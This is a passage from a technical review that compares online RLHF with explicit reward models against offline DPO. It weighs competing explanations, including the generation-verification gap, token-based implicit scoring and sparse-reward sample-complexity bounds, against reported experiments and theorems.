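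Online training might also be easier to optimise. Since both methods minimise the same loss, the researchers tested one version of this idea, in which redundant examples reduce the computation needed to find a good policy. They added prompts from the supervised dataset, which nearly tripled the data for online DPO. The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 at 1.4B and from 60.8 to 61.2 at 2.8B. The extra data helped little, but the original data may already have provided most of the computational benefit.

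A fourth possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data than policies do. The Reddit comparisons include summaries from many different models, so the team built a narrower dataset in which the supervised 1.4B model wrote both summaries and GPT-4o chose the winner. If variety explained the gain from online training, that gain should have been smaller on this dataset. Online DPO on top of the offline policy still gained 8.4 points, from 56.8 to 65.2. The researchers count this as evidence against the explanation.

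One result from the same experiment fits their hypothesis less well. On the data labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO starting from the supervised checkpoint beat offline DPO by only 2.0 points, compared with 6.4 on the human data. Swamy and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the reward model was relabelling summaries from the same source as those GPT-4o had already labelled. But the task and its generation-verification gap had not changed, so if learning a simple reward first narrows the search, it should have helped here too.

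The large gain appeared only when the summaries came from the improved offline policy, which suggests that the source of the new responses matters. Shi and colleagues' result on misspecified classes could explain this without assuming that the reward is simple, because in their analysis fresh pairs help by concentrating on responses the current policy prefers. However, they assumed true preference labels, whereas here the reward model had to imitate GPT-4o.

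The last explanation is that explicit reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues confirm the pattern but don't think it settles the matter, because the explicit models were already better on familiar ones. They measured validation likelihood, which reflects how much probability a reward model gives to labellers' choices on unseen comparisons, with 0.5 for a model that guesses:

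| Reward model | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit, with a reference policy (DPO) | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit, without a reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |

In best-of-N tests, which keep the highest-scoring of N sampled summaries, the three types ranked in the same order once N was large enough. The researchers think implicit models do worse because they have to learn something as complicated as a generator.

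The results could also reflect the training settings. The explicit models used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the implicit models' rate, which the team had kept low because that gave better DPO policies. Likelihood also depends on the margins between scores, so a model that orders every pair correctly but by tiny margins scores close to 0.5. A small learning rate combined with a small β keeps margins small. The best-of-N results avoid this margin problem because they depend only on the order of the scores. Without a reference policy, the implicit model's deficit also shrank from 0.026 at 1.4B to 0.012 at 2.8B, but two sizes are too few to tell whether it would disappear in larger models.

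### Reward-model size and the amount of data

To support the claim that judging summaries is easier than writing them, Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the reward model. They sampled up to 25 summaries per prompt from a 1.4B or a 6.9B policy and used explicit reward models of 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B to choose the best. The 1.4B reward model did nearly as well as the 6.9B one when the policy was 6.9B, and the larger reward model brought no visible improvement when the policy was 1.4B. A larger policy did improve the results. They conclude that representing the reward takes a smaller network than representing the policy. No other experiment includes the 6.9B model, so the evidence for the online gain comes only from the 1.4B and 2.8B models.

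The results could be flat for other reasons. The policies sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a model choose its most likely token almost every time, so the 25 summaries may have been too similar for a better reward model to make much difference. Noisy labels also limit what a reward model of any size can learn from these comparisons. The benefit of a larger policy may reflect better pretraining, and doesn't measure how complicated the optimal policy is. NVIDIA's reward models did become more accurate with size, so the lack of any effect doesn't hold for preferences in general.

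Even if a 1.4B network is enough for judging summaries, the classical bound is still vacuous at that size. The experiment is at most indirect evidence about effective complexity. Swamy and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods, which try to identify the computations inside a network, might eventually measure effective complexity directly.

A statistical advantage should also depend on how much data there is. Swamy and colleagues trained offline and online DPO on smaller and smaller fractions of the comparisons, starting from the supervised checkpoint, and found a fairly steady gap of 10 to 12 points in win rate. The gap was 6 points in the main comparison of the paper's later version, which omits the data-size experiment.

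Their hypothesis predicts that the gap vanishes with unlimited data, since enough comparisons would determine the policy without a reward model. They explain the steady gap by suggesting that reward models grow more complicated with more data but remain simpler than their optimal policies, and that the full dataset is far too small to determine the policy. But in the feature-counting bounds, both errors shrink as 1/√n, so the difference between them should halve when the data quadruples. Win rates needn't follow ranking errors that closely, so a steady gap doesn't refute the hypothesis. Still, if the hypothesis is compatible with both a steady gap and a shrinking one, neither is strong evidence for it.

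### Two tasks on which the gain should vanish

The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from two tests it could have failed. If online training helps only because judging is easier than generating, the gain should disappear when the two are equally hard. Swamy and colleagues tried to make them equally hard, once by simplifying the policy and once by making the reward more complicated.

To simplify the policy, they asked for two-word summaries of at most five tokens. These are close to the limiting case of a one-token response, where there are no continuations to sum over and a reward can be converted into a policy by exponentiating and rescaling it. GPT-4o wrote the pairs, labelled them, wrote the reference summaries and judged the results on 6,000 prompts. Offline DPO raised the 1.4B model's win rate from 6.3% to 21.9%, and online DPO on top of it raised the rate to 23.2%. Online DPO therefore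 added 1.3 points, compared with 8.4 in the experiment with full-length summaries and GPT-4o labels.

However, shortening the summaries not only changed how hard they were to write but also left far fewer plausible responses. A fixed number of comparisons represents this smaller set much better, so coverage theory also predicts a smaller gain. At a temperature of 0.1, many of the 25 two-word samples may have been identical, leaving the reward model little to rank.

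To make the reward more complex, the researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how many words of a human reference summary also appear, in the same order, in the model's summary. They ranked samples from the supervised model by this score, and neither the policy nor the reward model was given the reference. An exact judge would need to store the reference summary for every prompt, and a policy with the same table could copy it out, so judging and generating should be about equally hard. Offline DPO scored 0.354, online DPO on top of it scored 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO scored 0.358. Online DPO no longer improved on offline DPO, although the second offline pass showed that some improvement was still possible.

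The obvious alternative explanation is that the reward model was inaccurate. It had to score how well a summary matched a text without access to that text, which even a very large network can't do reliably for new posts. Online training against an inaccurate reward model should fail whether or not generating is harder than judging. On this interpretation, the experiment shows that the two-stage method needs a reward that can be learned, which is common ground among the competing accounts. Measuring the reward models' accuracy on held-out pairs in both tests would help distinguish the explanations. If online training failed to help even with an accurate reward model, the hypothesis would have much stronger support.

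Both predictions came true, and none of the five rival explanations had been used to forecast either result. But the evidence comes from one 1.4B model and variants of a single task, with one round of online training in each run. GPT-4o judged both the two-word test and the main comparison, so any bias it has toward a particular style of summary could affect the results.

### Evidence from newer models

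Work on newer models has reproduced the gain from online training more often than it has tested this explanation for it. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on mathematics with checkable answers and on open-ended instructions. Online DPO, semi-online DPO and GRPO, a popular reinforcement-learning algorithm, performed about equally well, and all three did much better than offline training. In the mathematical tasks, though, checking each new answer adds information that no earlier comparison contained. The data-processing puzzle therefore doesn't arise in those tasks, and a gain on them isn't evidence that a learned reward is simple.

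*Humanline* (2025) also reports wide agreement that online training can reach better final results, though it takes more computation and is less stable. It cites a finding that PPO restricted to a fixed dataset performs about as well as offline DPO. This suggests that fresh data matters more than the choice of algorithm, which is consistent with the hypothesis but also with most competing explanations. The paper has its own explanation for the advantage of online training and describes it as complementary to the one Swamy and colleagues give.

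The generation-verification gap now has some support outside summarisation. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had 4B and 8B Qwen3 models write several stories for a prompt and choose the best by comparing every pair. In comparisons judged by GPT-5.2, the chosen stories did better than single samples even when the model had only two to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8B model. Training a 4B model on such comparisons, with criteria that changed over time, produced stories that human readers preferred to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

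Motwani and colleagues define the gap as the quality of the selected response minus that of an average one, so any judge that chooses even slightly better than chance has a gap. The measurement shows that the model's judgement is useful for improving its writing, but not that a good judge is a simpler function than a good writer or needs less data to learn. The judge was also the original model following instructions, and was not fitted to comparisons. With a fixed list of criteria, the policy's reward kept rising after its win rate stopped improving, so a judge can be good enough to choose among ordinary samples and still be a poor target for long training.

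Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use the simpler-reward argument in *DDO-RM* to motivate a new way of turning reward scores into a policy update. In a test on a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, their method ordered 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, compared with 52.4% for DPO. They call the results preliminary and note that DPO had no reward model, so the comparison can't show that the reward was easier to learn.

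The results hardest to reconcile with the hypothesis come from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), which trained language models as judges and used them to improve policies. A 1.7B judge trained on its own responses improved little and didn't improve the policy. The paper concludes that the judge needs to be more capable than the policy, whereas in the Reddit experiments a much smaller reward model was enough. Another test trained three judges from the same 32B model, varying only which model's responses they were trained on. All three became more accurate on held-out data similar to their training data, but the two trained on other models' responses didn't improve the policy. If the judges had learned a simple, general rule for what makes a good answer, it should have carried over from one model's answers to another's. These judges write out a verdict and work on mathematics, so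 the result may not apply to a scalar reward model for summaries.

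## The view that the difference lies in how the score is computed

Swamy and colleagues think implicit reward models rank responses less well because they have to learn something as complicated as a generator, while Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how the score is computed. An implicit model computes its score from the probabilities of the specific tokens in a response, whereas an explicit model uses a representation of the finished text. Razin and colleagues argue that the implicit model therefore depends on wording and misjudges familiar content in unfamiliar words.

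Lin, Seto and colleagues had already reported in 2024 that DPO's implicit reward generalises less well to unfamiliar data than a standard reward model (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization*). Swamy and colleagues point out that this comparison changed two things at once, because a DPO model both adds up token scores and subtracts those of a reference policy. Razin and colleagues test the two features separately.

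### Judging without generating

Razin and colleagues first try to rule out the difficulty of generating as the explanation. Suppose every response to a prompt is either right or wrong. They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every right response at least δ above every wrong one. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward model can be such a verifier even if its policy produces right responses at most exp(δ/β) times as often as the reference policy does.

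The proof constructs the policy by multiplying the reference probabilities of right responses by exp(δ/β), leaving those of wrong responses unchanged, and then rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to one. The implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), is then exactly δ higher for right responses than for wrong ones. Rescaling only lowers probabilities, so no right response's probability increases by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

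Suppose the reference policy answers correctly once in a million attempts. With β = 0.01, the value in the paper's main experiments, and a margin of 0.01, the factor is e, or about 2.7, so the new policy answers correctly about 2.7 times in a million. Although it ranks every right response above every wrong one, it is correct too rarely to be useful for finding an answer.

But the margin in this example is very small. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a difference of 0.01 gives the right response a 50.25% chance of winning, and training on the logistic loss would keep widening the gap. In the paper's chat experiments, the average training loss fell below 0.04, which corresponds to a margin of about 3.2 if every pair has the same margin. With β = 0.01, the factor is then e^320, or about 10^139, which is so large that the theorem's limit excludes nothing.

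A policy with a large margin for every right response over every wrong one must also generate well. If π/π_ref is at least exp(δ/β) times larger for every right response than for any wrong one, the odds of a right answer must grow by at least that factor. A policy with a margin of 3.2 over all wrong responses would almost always answer correctly. In practice, an implicit model can have large margins on the pairs it is given and still generate badly, because those pairs leave out most of the other texts it could write.

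### The Hamiltonian-cycle test

This happened when Razin and colleagues trained both types of reward model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles. Each prompt listed the vertices and connections of a 10-vertex graph. Both responses were orderings of the vertices, but only the preferred one formed a closed route through all of them. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 such pairs for 15 passes and tested it on 200 more.

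| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| Test accuracy | 0.980 | 0.993 |
| Correct cycles generated | – | 0 |

The two types differed in test accuracy by fewer than three examples out of 200, so they effectively tied. The implicit model's policy didn't produce a correct cycle for any training or test graph. Results were similar for other graph sizes, densities and values of β.

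We shouldn't conclude much from the zero, because the researchers drew only one sample per prompt. No successes in 1,200 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.25%. Ten vertices can form 181,440 different cycles, so if a graph contains only one of them, random orderings would succeed once in 181,440 attempts. The trained policy could succeed hundreds of times more often than that and still have had no successes in this test.

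Checking a cycle is also unusually easy token by token, since it only requires looking for a connection between each vertex and the next. In these graphs about 17 of the 45 possible connections exist, so a random ordering would contain about six missing ones, and noticing any one of them is enough to reject it. An implicit model can lower its score at each missing connection without planning ahead. The test shows that a model can learn to judge some hard-to-generate answers without learning to generate them, but not that an implicit model would do equally well on a quality that is only apparent once the response is finished.

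### How one training step changes the two scores

Razin and colleagues then ask how one training step on a pair changes the score of a response outside the training data. To simplify the analysis, they freeze the backbone and train only the last layer. That layer is the head u in the explicit model and, in the implicit model, the output layer that produces token probabilities.

Let A be the preferred response in the training pair and B the rejected one. For another prompt x′ and response y′, the explicit score changes by

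Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · ⟨h(x′, y′), h(x, A) − h(x, B)⟩,

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model still gave to the wrong choice. The score rises if the hidden representation of the new response is more closely aligned with that of A than with that of B. The tokens matter only through the representation. Pretrained networks tend to represent texts with similar meanings similarly, so a paraphrase of A should gain along with A.

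The implicit score behaves differently. In the simplest case, each response is a single token, either "yes", "certainly", "no" or "nope". Suppose "yes" is the preferred response in the training pair and "no" is the rejected one. A small training step raises the raw score of "yes", lowers that of "no" by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. The model then converts the raw scores into probabilities that sum to one.

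| | yes | certainly | no | nope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before the step | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Change in raw score (in units of the step) | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Change in log-probability | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

When training raises the probability of "yes", the probability of "certainly" falls even though it means the same thing, because the probabilities must sum to one. "Nope" loses exactly as much as "certainly", so the model has learned nothing about which of these two unseen answers is better.

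For longer responses, the change in score is a sum over every pair of one token from the new response and one from the training response. Each term is the similarity of the two hidden representations, multiplied by a coefficient between −2 and 2 that depends on the tokens. The coefficient is positive when the tokens are the same but can be negative when they differ, and it probably will be negative when each token would have been a likely choice in the other's place, as with synonyms in a paraphrase. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the preferred one, or raise the score of one that means the same as the rejected one.

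Theorem 2 makes this precise for one-token responses and a frozen backbone, if both models can fit the training data. The implicit model's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens is exactly 50% throughout training. Its rewards all start at zero because the policy starts out equal to the reference, and training never changes the difference in reward between two unseen tokens, so every such pair remains a tie. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every pair that the widest-margin separator of the training representations ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues note that Im and Li obtained a more favourable result for implicit models under similar conditions, but only for new prompts with the same responses as in training.

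The classical argument would also favour the explicit model in this setting. With a frozen 7B backbone, the explicit model would learn only the 4,096 weights of its head, while the implicit model would learn the roughly 205 million weights of its output layer. Freezing the backbone thus restores the small reward class that reward models lack in normal training. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether the explicit model does better because of how it computes its score or because it has far fewer weights to learn. Separating these explanations requires experiments that train the whole network, which Razin and colleagues also ran.

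### Paraphrases of four short answers

In the first of these experiments, each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no". They trained both types of reward model to prefer agreement on 80 prompts, starting from four language models of 1B to 1.5B parameters. They then tested the reward models on paraphrases of the answers, such as "My response would be certainly" against "I lean toward nope".

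Both types of model ranked the original answers perfectly, including on 40 new prompts. On the paraphrases, the explicit models remained perfect, but the implicit models got only about 2% right. That is far worse than guessing, so the implicit models had learned something that led them to rank the wrong answers higher.

The cue may have been the word "My", which begins half of the disagreeing answers in training and both agreeing paraphrases. An implicit model that had learned to penalise "My" at the start of an answer would reverse the correct order. That would be a clear case of relying on a superficial token, which the explicit models did not do. But the 2% accuracy probably depends on these particular sentences, and other paraphrases might have produced an accuracy near 50%, or a high one.

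### Chat, mathematics and code

The larger experiments used six instruction-tuned Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1B to 8B parameters. Razin and colleagues trained an explicit and an implicit reward model from each, with three random seeds. One set of runs used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat comparisons, and the other used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of right and wrong mathematical solutions. They used GPT-4.1 to paraphrase the UltraFeedback test responses and translate them into French and Spanish. They checked 40 of the paraphrases by hand and found that 39 kept the original meaning.

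The table gives the average accuracy in per cent for the models trained on UltraFeedback.

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 |

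The explicit model won all 18 comparisons on the ordinary test set and all 18 on the paraphrases. It won none on code, where the implicit model won 72% of the comparisons and the rest were ties, defined as accuracies within one percentage point of each other.

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit models are less robust than explicit ones to changes in wording. The explicit models were more accurate on the reworded responses, but they were already ahead by 10.6 points before any rewording. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by 6.5 points for the explicit models and 6.7 for the implicit ones, so the gap hardly changed. Translation into French, which replaces nearly every token, lowered accuracy by 10.7 points for the explicit models and only 3.0 for the implicit ones. If implicit models mainly relied on particular tokens, translation should have hurt them more. The researchers partly answer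 this objection by treating the ordinary test set as a change in wording too, because its responses resemble the training responses in meaning but not in their exact words. That could explain the initial gap, but not why translation narrows it.

The models trained on RewardMATH support the explanation better.

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| RewardMATH | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 98.8 | 51.5 |
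| RewardBench, code | 60.4 | 74.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 48.7 | 47.5 |

Here the two types started with similar accuracy. On mathematics problems from another source, the explicit models stayed almost perfect while the implicit ones fell to chance, the drop that the token explanation predicts. Still, reward models this small are unlikely to have learned to check mathematics with 97% to 99% accuracy from 1,000 examples. They may instead have learned a difference in style between the right and wrong solutions, which the explicit models may also have recognised in the second dataset. On chat responses both types scored slightly below chance, so neither had learned anything useful for judging them.

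The implicit models led on code after both kinds of training. The token explanation does not account for this lead, because it predicts only that explicit models should lose their advantage when the subject changes. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that other factors must be involved and leave them to future work.

The training sets were also small. After five passes, both types ordered more than 99% of their training pairs correctly, so they had probably memorised many of them. Developers usually train on tens of thousands of comparisons, often for a single pass. A model trained on many ways of expressing the same preference may depend less on individual words, but these experiments didn't vary the amount of data.

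### Which part of the computation matters

Razin and colleagues tested two of the differences between explicit and implicit models using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built an explicit model that averages the hidden representations at every token of the response instead of using only the last one, and an implicit model without a reference policy. Neither change removed the gap, so neither the intermediate representations nor the reference policy explains it.

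They also tested a generative reward model. Its input is the prompt and response, followed by a question asking whether the answer is correct, and its score is the probability it assigns to "Yes". It keeps the full output layer, so it has as many weights as the implicit model. But it ranked responses much more like the explicit model, with 71.4% accuracy on UltraFeedback and 66.7% on the paraphrases. After training on RewardMATH, it scored 91.8% on the mathematics problems from RewardBench, where the implicit model scored 51.5%.

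This comparison matters for the classical argument because a difference in the number of weights can't explain the gap between two models that have the same number. The generative and explicit models both score a response after reading all of it, without adding up the probabilities of its tokens. However, the generative model used a different loss, which trains it to answer "Yes" for each preferred response and "No" for each rejected one. That loss might contribute to its better results.

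### Evidence from released models

Zhou and Li provide newer evidence in RMGAP, their benchmark of user preferences. For each task, language models wrote four responses in different styles, for instance a terse legal definition of armed robbery and a chatty explanation for teenagers. For each response, a language model then wrote a prompt for which that response was the most suitable of the four. A reward model has to pick the response that best suits the prompt.

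Two of the models are from the Tulu 3 family and have the same 8B backbone. The explicit reward model ordered 62.7% of pairs correctly, and the implicit reward of the DPO policy ordered 55.4%. When choosing among all four responses, they scored 39.3% and 31.1%, compared with 25% for guessing. The explicit model led in all four domains (chat, writing, reasoning and safety).

This result agrees with earlier reports but can't establish the cause. Zhou and Li tested models as their developers had released them, and these models differ in their training data as well as in how they compute scores. The benchmark also rewords the prompts rather than the responses, so it does not directly test whether a model depends on the response's wording.

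Two other results show that the type of score doesn't determine accuracy on its own. RM-Mistral-7B, an explicit model, ordered only 50.0% of pairs correctly. EndoRM, which like the DPO policy builds its score from token probabilities, reached 61.3% with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, close to the explicit Tulu model's result. It adds up the token log-probabilities of an ordinary instruction-tuned model and gives earlier tokens more weight. The base models differ, so the comparison is loose, but a token-based score can clearly be more accurate than the DPO policy's.

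### How far this contradicts the simple-reward hypothesis

Theorem 1 refutes the claim that an implicit model has to become a good generator before it can judge. It does not refute the simple-reward hypothesis, which is that a policy takes more comparisons to learn than a reward. The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that training would find it or how many comparisons that would take. The Hamiltonian-cycle test can't settle this either, because the researchers report only one training-set size, at which both types of model were close to perfect.

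The two-stage method would produce exactly the policy in Theorem 1. If an explicit reward gives δ to right responses and 0 to wrong ones, optimising it exactly with a KL penalty of the same β multiplies the reference probability of right responses by exp(δ/β) before rescaling. By the equivalence theorem, reinforcement learning would therefore also raise the success rate from one in a million to only 2.7 in a million. The policy rarely generates right responses because the reward is weak relative to β, and using an explicit reward model does not change that. A developer could fix this by reducing β in the second stage. With β twenty times smaller, the exact solution would answer correctly 99.8% of the time.

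The strength of the reward also determines how hard the policy is to compute. Suppose one first token raises the reference policy's chance of finishing correctly from one in a million to one in 100,000. If exp(δ/β) is 100, the exact solution makes this token only 0.1% more probable than the reference does. The policy can stay close to the reference until the response is nearly complete, so computing it takes little planning. If exp(δ/β) is 100 million, the token becomes about ten times more probable, and computing the policy requires working out from the start which tokens lead to a right answer. Swamy and colleagues' argument that policies are more complicated than rewards applies mainly to the second case, while Theorem 1 is most informative about the first.

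Razin and colleagues accept that a generation-verification gap may explain why policies trained by RLHF do better than those trained by DPO. They reject it only as an explanation for the difference in ranking accuracy, and suggest that reliance on token cues could also make DPO policies worse. Both explanations could be true, because if the correct token scores are hard to learn, a network may instead learn superficial cues that fit the training pairs. The lower validation likelihood of implicit models in the Pythia experiments is compatible with either.

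Their predictions differ most clearly for very short responses. Under the simple-reward hypothesis, an explicit model should lose its advantage when responses are only a word or two long. Theorem 2 shows that an explicit model can keep an advantage even on one-token responses, at least with a frozen backbone, if the test responses are new and the hidden representations are well structured. Swamy and colleagues' test with two-word summaries doesn't decide between the two explanations, because they measured policy quality and not how accurately each type of reward model ranked summaries with unseen words.

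The predictions also differ when models are tested on a new subject. Writing correct code is generally harder than checking it, so the simple-reward hypothesis suggests that explicit models should do better on code, but implicit models did better in Razin and colleagues' experiments. However, neither training set focused on code, and the hypothesis is mainly about how efficiently a model learns the task it trains on.

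The Hamiltonian-cycle task could be adapted to separate the two explanations. If a graph has no connections beyond the cycle, a policy can complete the route by always moving to an unvisited neighbour. Extra connections create dead ends, so the policy has to search. Checking an ordering would be about equally hard in both kinds of graph if every rejected ordering used exactly two connections that the graph lacks. Researchers could train both types of reward model on between 100 and 10,000 pairs and record how many each needs to reach 95% accuracy. They could then repeat the test with the vertices in the responses written as words instead of digits.

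If the simple-reward hypothesis is right, the implicit model should need more pairs than the explicit one when the graph requires search, even if the test responses use the same digits as in training. If the token explanation is right, the two models should need about the same number of pairs when the test responses use digits, and the implicit model should do worse on both kinds of graph when they use words.

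## Guarantees that rest on the structure of the reward, not on its size

Even when the reward model and the policy are the same size, a guarantee could favour the two-stage method if the true reward has structure that a reward model can exploit and a policy can't. Shi and colleagues prove such a result for an example in which both models have d weights for each token and both model classes contain the truth, but the true reward uses only k of the first token's d features. They measure error as the squared difference between the learned and the true score gap, averaged over the pairs in the dataset. With n comparisons, a suitable reward learner has an error of order k log d / n, while DPO's error is at least of order d/n once n is large enough.

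### How a sparse reward becomes a dense policy

In this task a response consists of two tokens, a and then b. The first token has a list of features ψ(a), and the pair has another list, ψ(a, b). With β set to 1, the true reward is

r(a, b) = w · ψ(a) + ψ₁(a, b), with ψ₁(a, b) = ψ₁(b) + v · ψ(a),

where ψ₁ is the first entry of a list. The vector w is *sparse*, which means that only k of its d entries differ from zero, and v is dense. The term v · ψ(a) acts as a bonus for first tokens that make every continuation better.

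Shi and colleagues give both learners the correct weights for the second token, so only the first token's weights are unknown. The reward model scores the finished response and reads the bonus directly from ψ(a, b), so it only has to learn w.

The policy, by contrast, can act on the bonus only when it chooses a. When it chooses b, the bonus adds the same amount to the raw score of every possible b, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The policy's first-token weights must therefore be w + v. With four features, w might be (1, 0, 0, 0) and v might be (0.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1). The reward model then needs one non-zero weight, while the policy needs four, (1.3, −0.2, 0.5, 0.1).

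The extra part, v · ψ(a), is the soft value of the first token. Up to a constant, it is the logarithm of the average of e^(reward) over the continuations that the reference policy would produce. Swamy and colleagues attribute the complexity of policies to this planning problem, which is reduced here to a case small enough for a proof. Shi and colleagues expect longer responses to behave similarly, but their theorem covers only two-token responses. It also assumes an unusual dataset in which every response repeats its first token, so learning reduces to logistic regression on ψ(a).

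### The saving with 4,096 features

For a 7B model with d = 4,096, log d is 8.3. The saving depends on how sparse real rewards are. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement from Yao, He and Gastpar's *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025), where an effective reward head on a frozen backbone used between 4.2% and 7.5% of the features, or 172 to 307 of the 4,096.

| Features used (k) | k log d | d ÷ (k log d) | d ÷ (k log(d/k)) |
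|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83 | 49 | 68 |
| 172 | 1,431 | 2.9 | 7.5 |
| 307 | 2,554 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

The third column gives the factor by which the error falls under Shi and colleagues' rates, assuming equal constants. At the measured sparsity, the reward model reduces the error by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.9. The last column uses the slightly sharper rate that Yao and colleagues prove, k log(d/k)/n, which raises the factor to between 5 and 7.5. The two-stage method would have a very large advantage only if the reward depended on a handful of features.

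The proof that DPO can't do better than d/n applies only to very large datasets. The informal version of the theorem requires about d² comparisons, or 17 million. The formal version has an extra factor of log d, which raises the threshold to about 140 million, 1,500 times the 92,900 Reddit comparisons. Below that threshold, d/n is only an upper bound on DPO's error, so the actual error may be smaller.

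The reward learner with the error k log d / n is also impractical. This ℓ0-constrained estimator tries every set of k features and keeps the one that fits best. With 10 features out of 4,096 there are more than 10²⁹ sets. A practical alternative is the ℓ1-regularised estimator, which adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values and so pushes most of them to zero. Shi and colleagues prove an error of order sqrt(k log d / n) for it. That is below d/n only while

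n < d² / (k log d),

which is about 200,000 comparisons for k = 10. The lower bound for DPO begins at about d² log d. Leaving constants aside, there is no dataset size at which the theorem puts the practical estimator ahead of DPO.

Yao and colleagues prove a faster rate, k log d / n, for the practical ℓ1 estimator under an extra condition on how the features of the compared pairs vary together. If the two-token task meets this condition, the ℓ1 estimator would also beat DPO's lower bound, but Shi and colleagues use only the slower rate. Ordinary reward-model training uses neither estimator and minimises the plain logistic loss, which gives an error of order d/n, the same as DPO's upper bound.

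The comparison also lets the reward model use information that the direct learner has but doesn't use. The dense vector v is part of the features, which both learners have, and not a fact about people's preferences. Because the second token's weights are known too, a direct learner could calculate v by averaging over the possible second tokens, then search only for policies whose first-token weights differ from v in k places. The lemma that Shi and colleagues prove for the reward model also covers this search, so the direct learner's error would fall to order k log d / n. The lower bound applies to direct learners that don't calculate v this way.

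As in the maze, a direct learner loses its disadvantage once it has the shorter list of policies. With two tokens, calculating v takes one sum for each first token. With 53 tokens, the sum is too large to compute, and an explicit reward model lets a developer postpone it to the reinforcement-learning stage. The theorem supports the claim that learning the reward first saves computation more strongly than the claim that comparisons contain more information about rewards than about policies.

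A second theorem extends the result to policy quality, measured by expected reward minus the KL penalty. For RLHF with the ℓ0 estimator, the shortfall from the best policy is at most of order sqrt(dk log d / n), and for DPO it is at least of order d²/n in the worst case. With k = 10 and constants ignored, these bounds guarantee an advantage for RLHF only between about 140 million and 830 million comparisons, and with 172 features they don't guarantee one at any number of comparisons.

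### The test with a few thousand comparisons

Shi and colleagues also compared the two methods on small datasets. Starting from the same fine-tuned GPT-2-large, they trained an implicit reward model with DPO and an explicit one on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, labelled either for which answer was safer or for which was better. They then used each model to rank new pairs. Both models reached at least 85% accuracy on their training pairs. As the dataset shrank, the explicit reward model came to outperform the implicit one on both kinds of label.

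This agrees with the simple-reward hypothesis, but it doesn't test the theorem. GPT-2-large has 1,280 features in Liu and colleagues' table, so the lower bound would start to apply at about 12 million comparisons, over a thousand times more than the largest dataset here. Neither method looked for sparse weights. The explicit model's lead could equally come from the difference in how the two models compute their scores, as Razin and colleagues argue. The settings may also matter. Both methods used the same learning rate, which may not suit both, and Shi and colleagues report little tuning. In one configuration, they also gave the explicit model six passes over the data instead of three to raise its training accuracy.

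### Frozen features and sparse heads

The simplest way to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on the size of the network is to train only a linear head on a frozen backbone. The head grows much more slowly than the network. In Liu and colleagues' table, LLaMA 70B has 8,192 features, only twice as many as the 7B version. Theorems about linear rewards then apply directly, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of the frozen features. Yao and colleagues say they make this assumption for simplicity and note that InstructGPT's developers trained the features as well.

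The case for sparsity is that people usually decide on a few grounds. Someone choosing a phone may look at the price, camera and interface and ignore where it was made. This is plausible for attributes that people can name, but the 4,096 entries of a hidden representation aren't such attributes. Rotating the representation's coordinates leaves the reward equally simple as a judgement, but its weights will generally no longer be sparse. The measured 4.2% to 7.5% is therefore more useful evidence than the phone example, though it describes a head that worked well and doesn't show that the true reward ignores the other features.

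Yao and colleagues also show that no method can do better than order k log(d/k)/n in the worst case when the features of the compared pairs vary in all d directions. More generally, the lower bound depends on how many directions the features vary in. If they vary in only 500 of 4,096 directions, a learner could need correspondingly fewer comparisons. This reduction comes from the data, so it would also help a direct method that uses the same features.

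The constants matter a great deal here. For the ℓ0 estimator, Yao and colleagues' bound on the squared error is

(24 ω² σ² / γ²) · (k log(d/k) + log(1/δ)) / n,

where σ measures the noise in people's choices, and ω and γ describe the shape of the logistic function. If true score gaps are at most 1 and σ is 1, they give ω = 0.73 and γ = 0.10, so the factor in front is about 1,280. With k = 10, d = 4,096, n = 92,900 and δ = 5%, the bound comes to 0.87. A reward model that gave every response the same score would have a squared error of at most 1. So even with ten relevant features and more comparisons than NVIDIA used, the bound excludes almost nothing. The rate is still informative about how the error changes with k, d and n.

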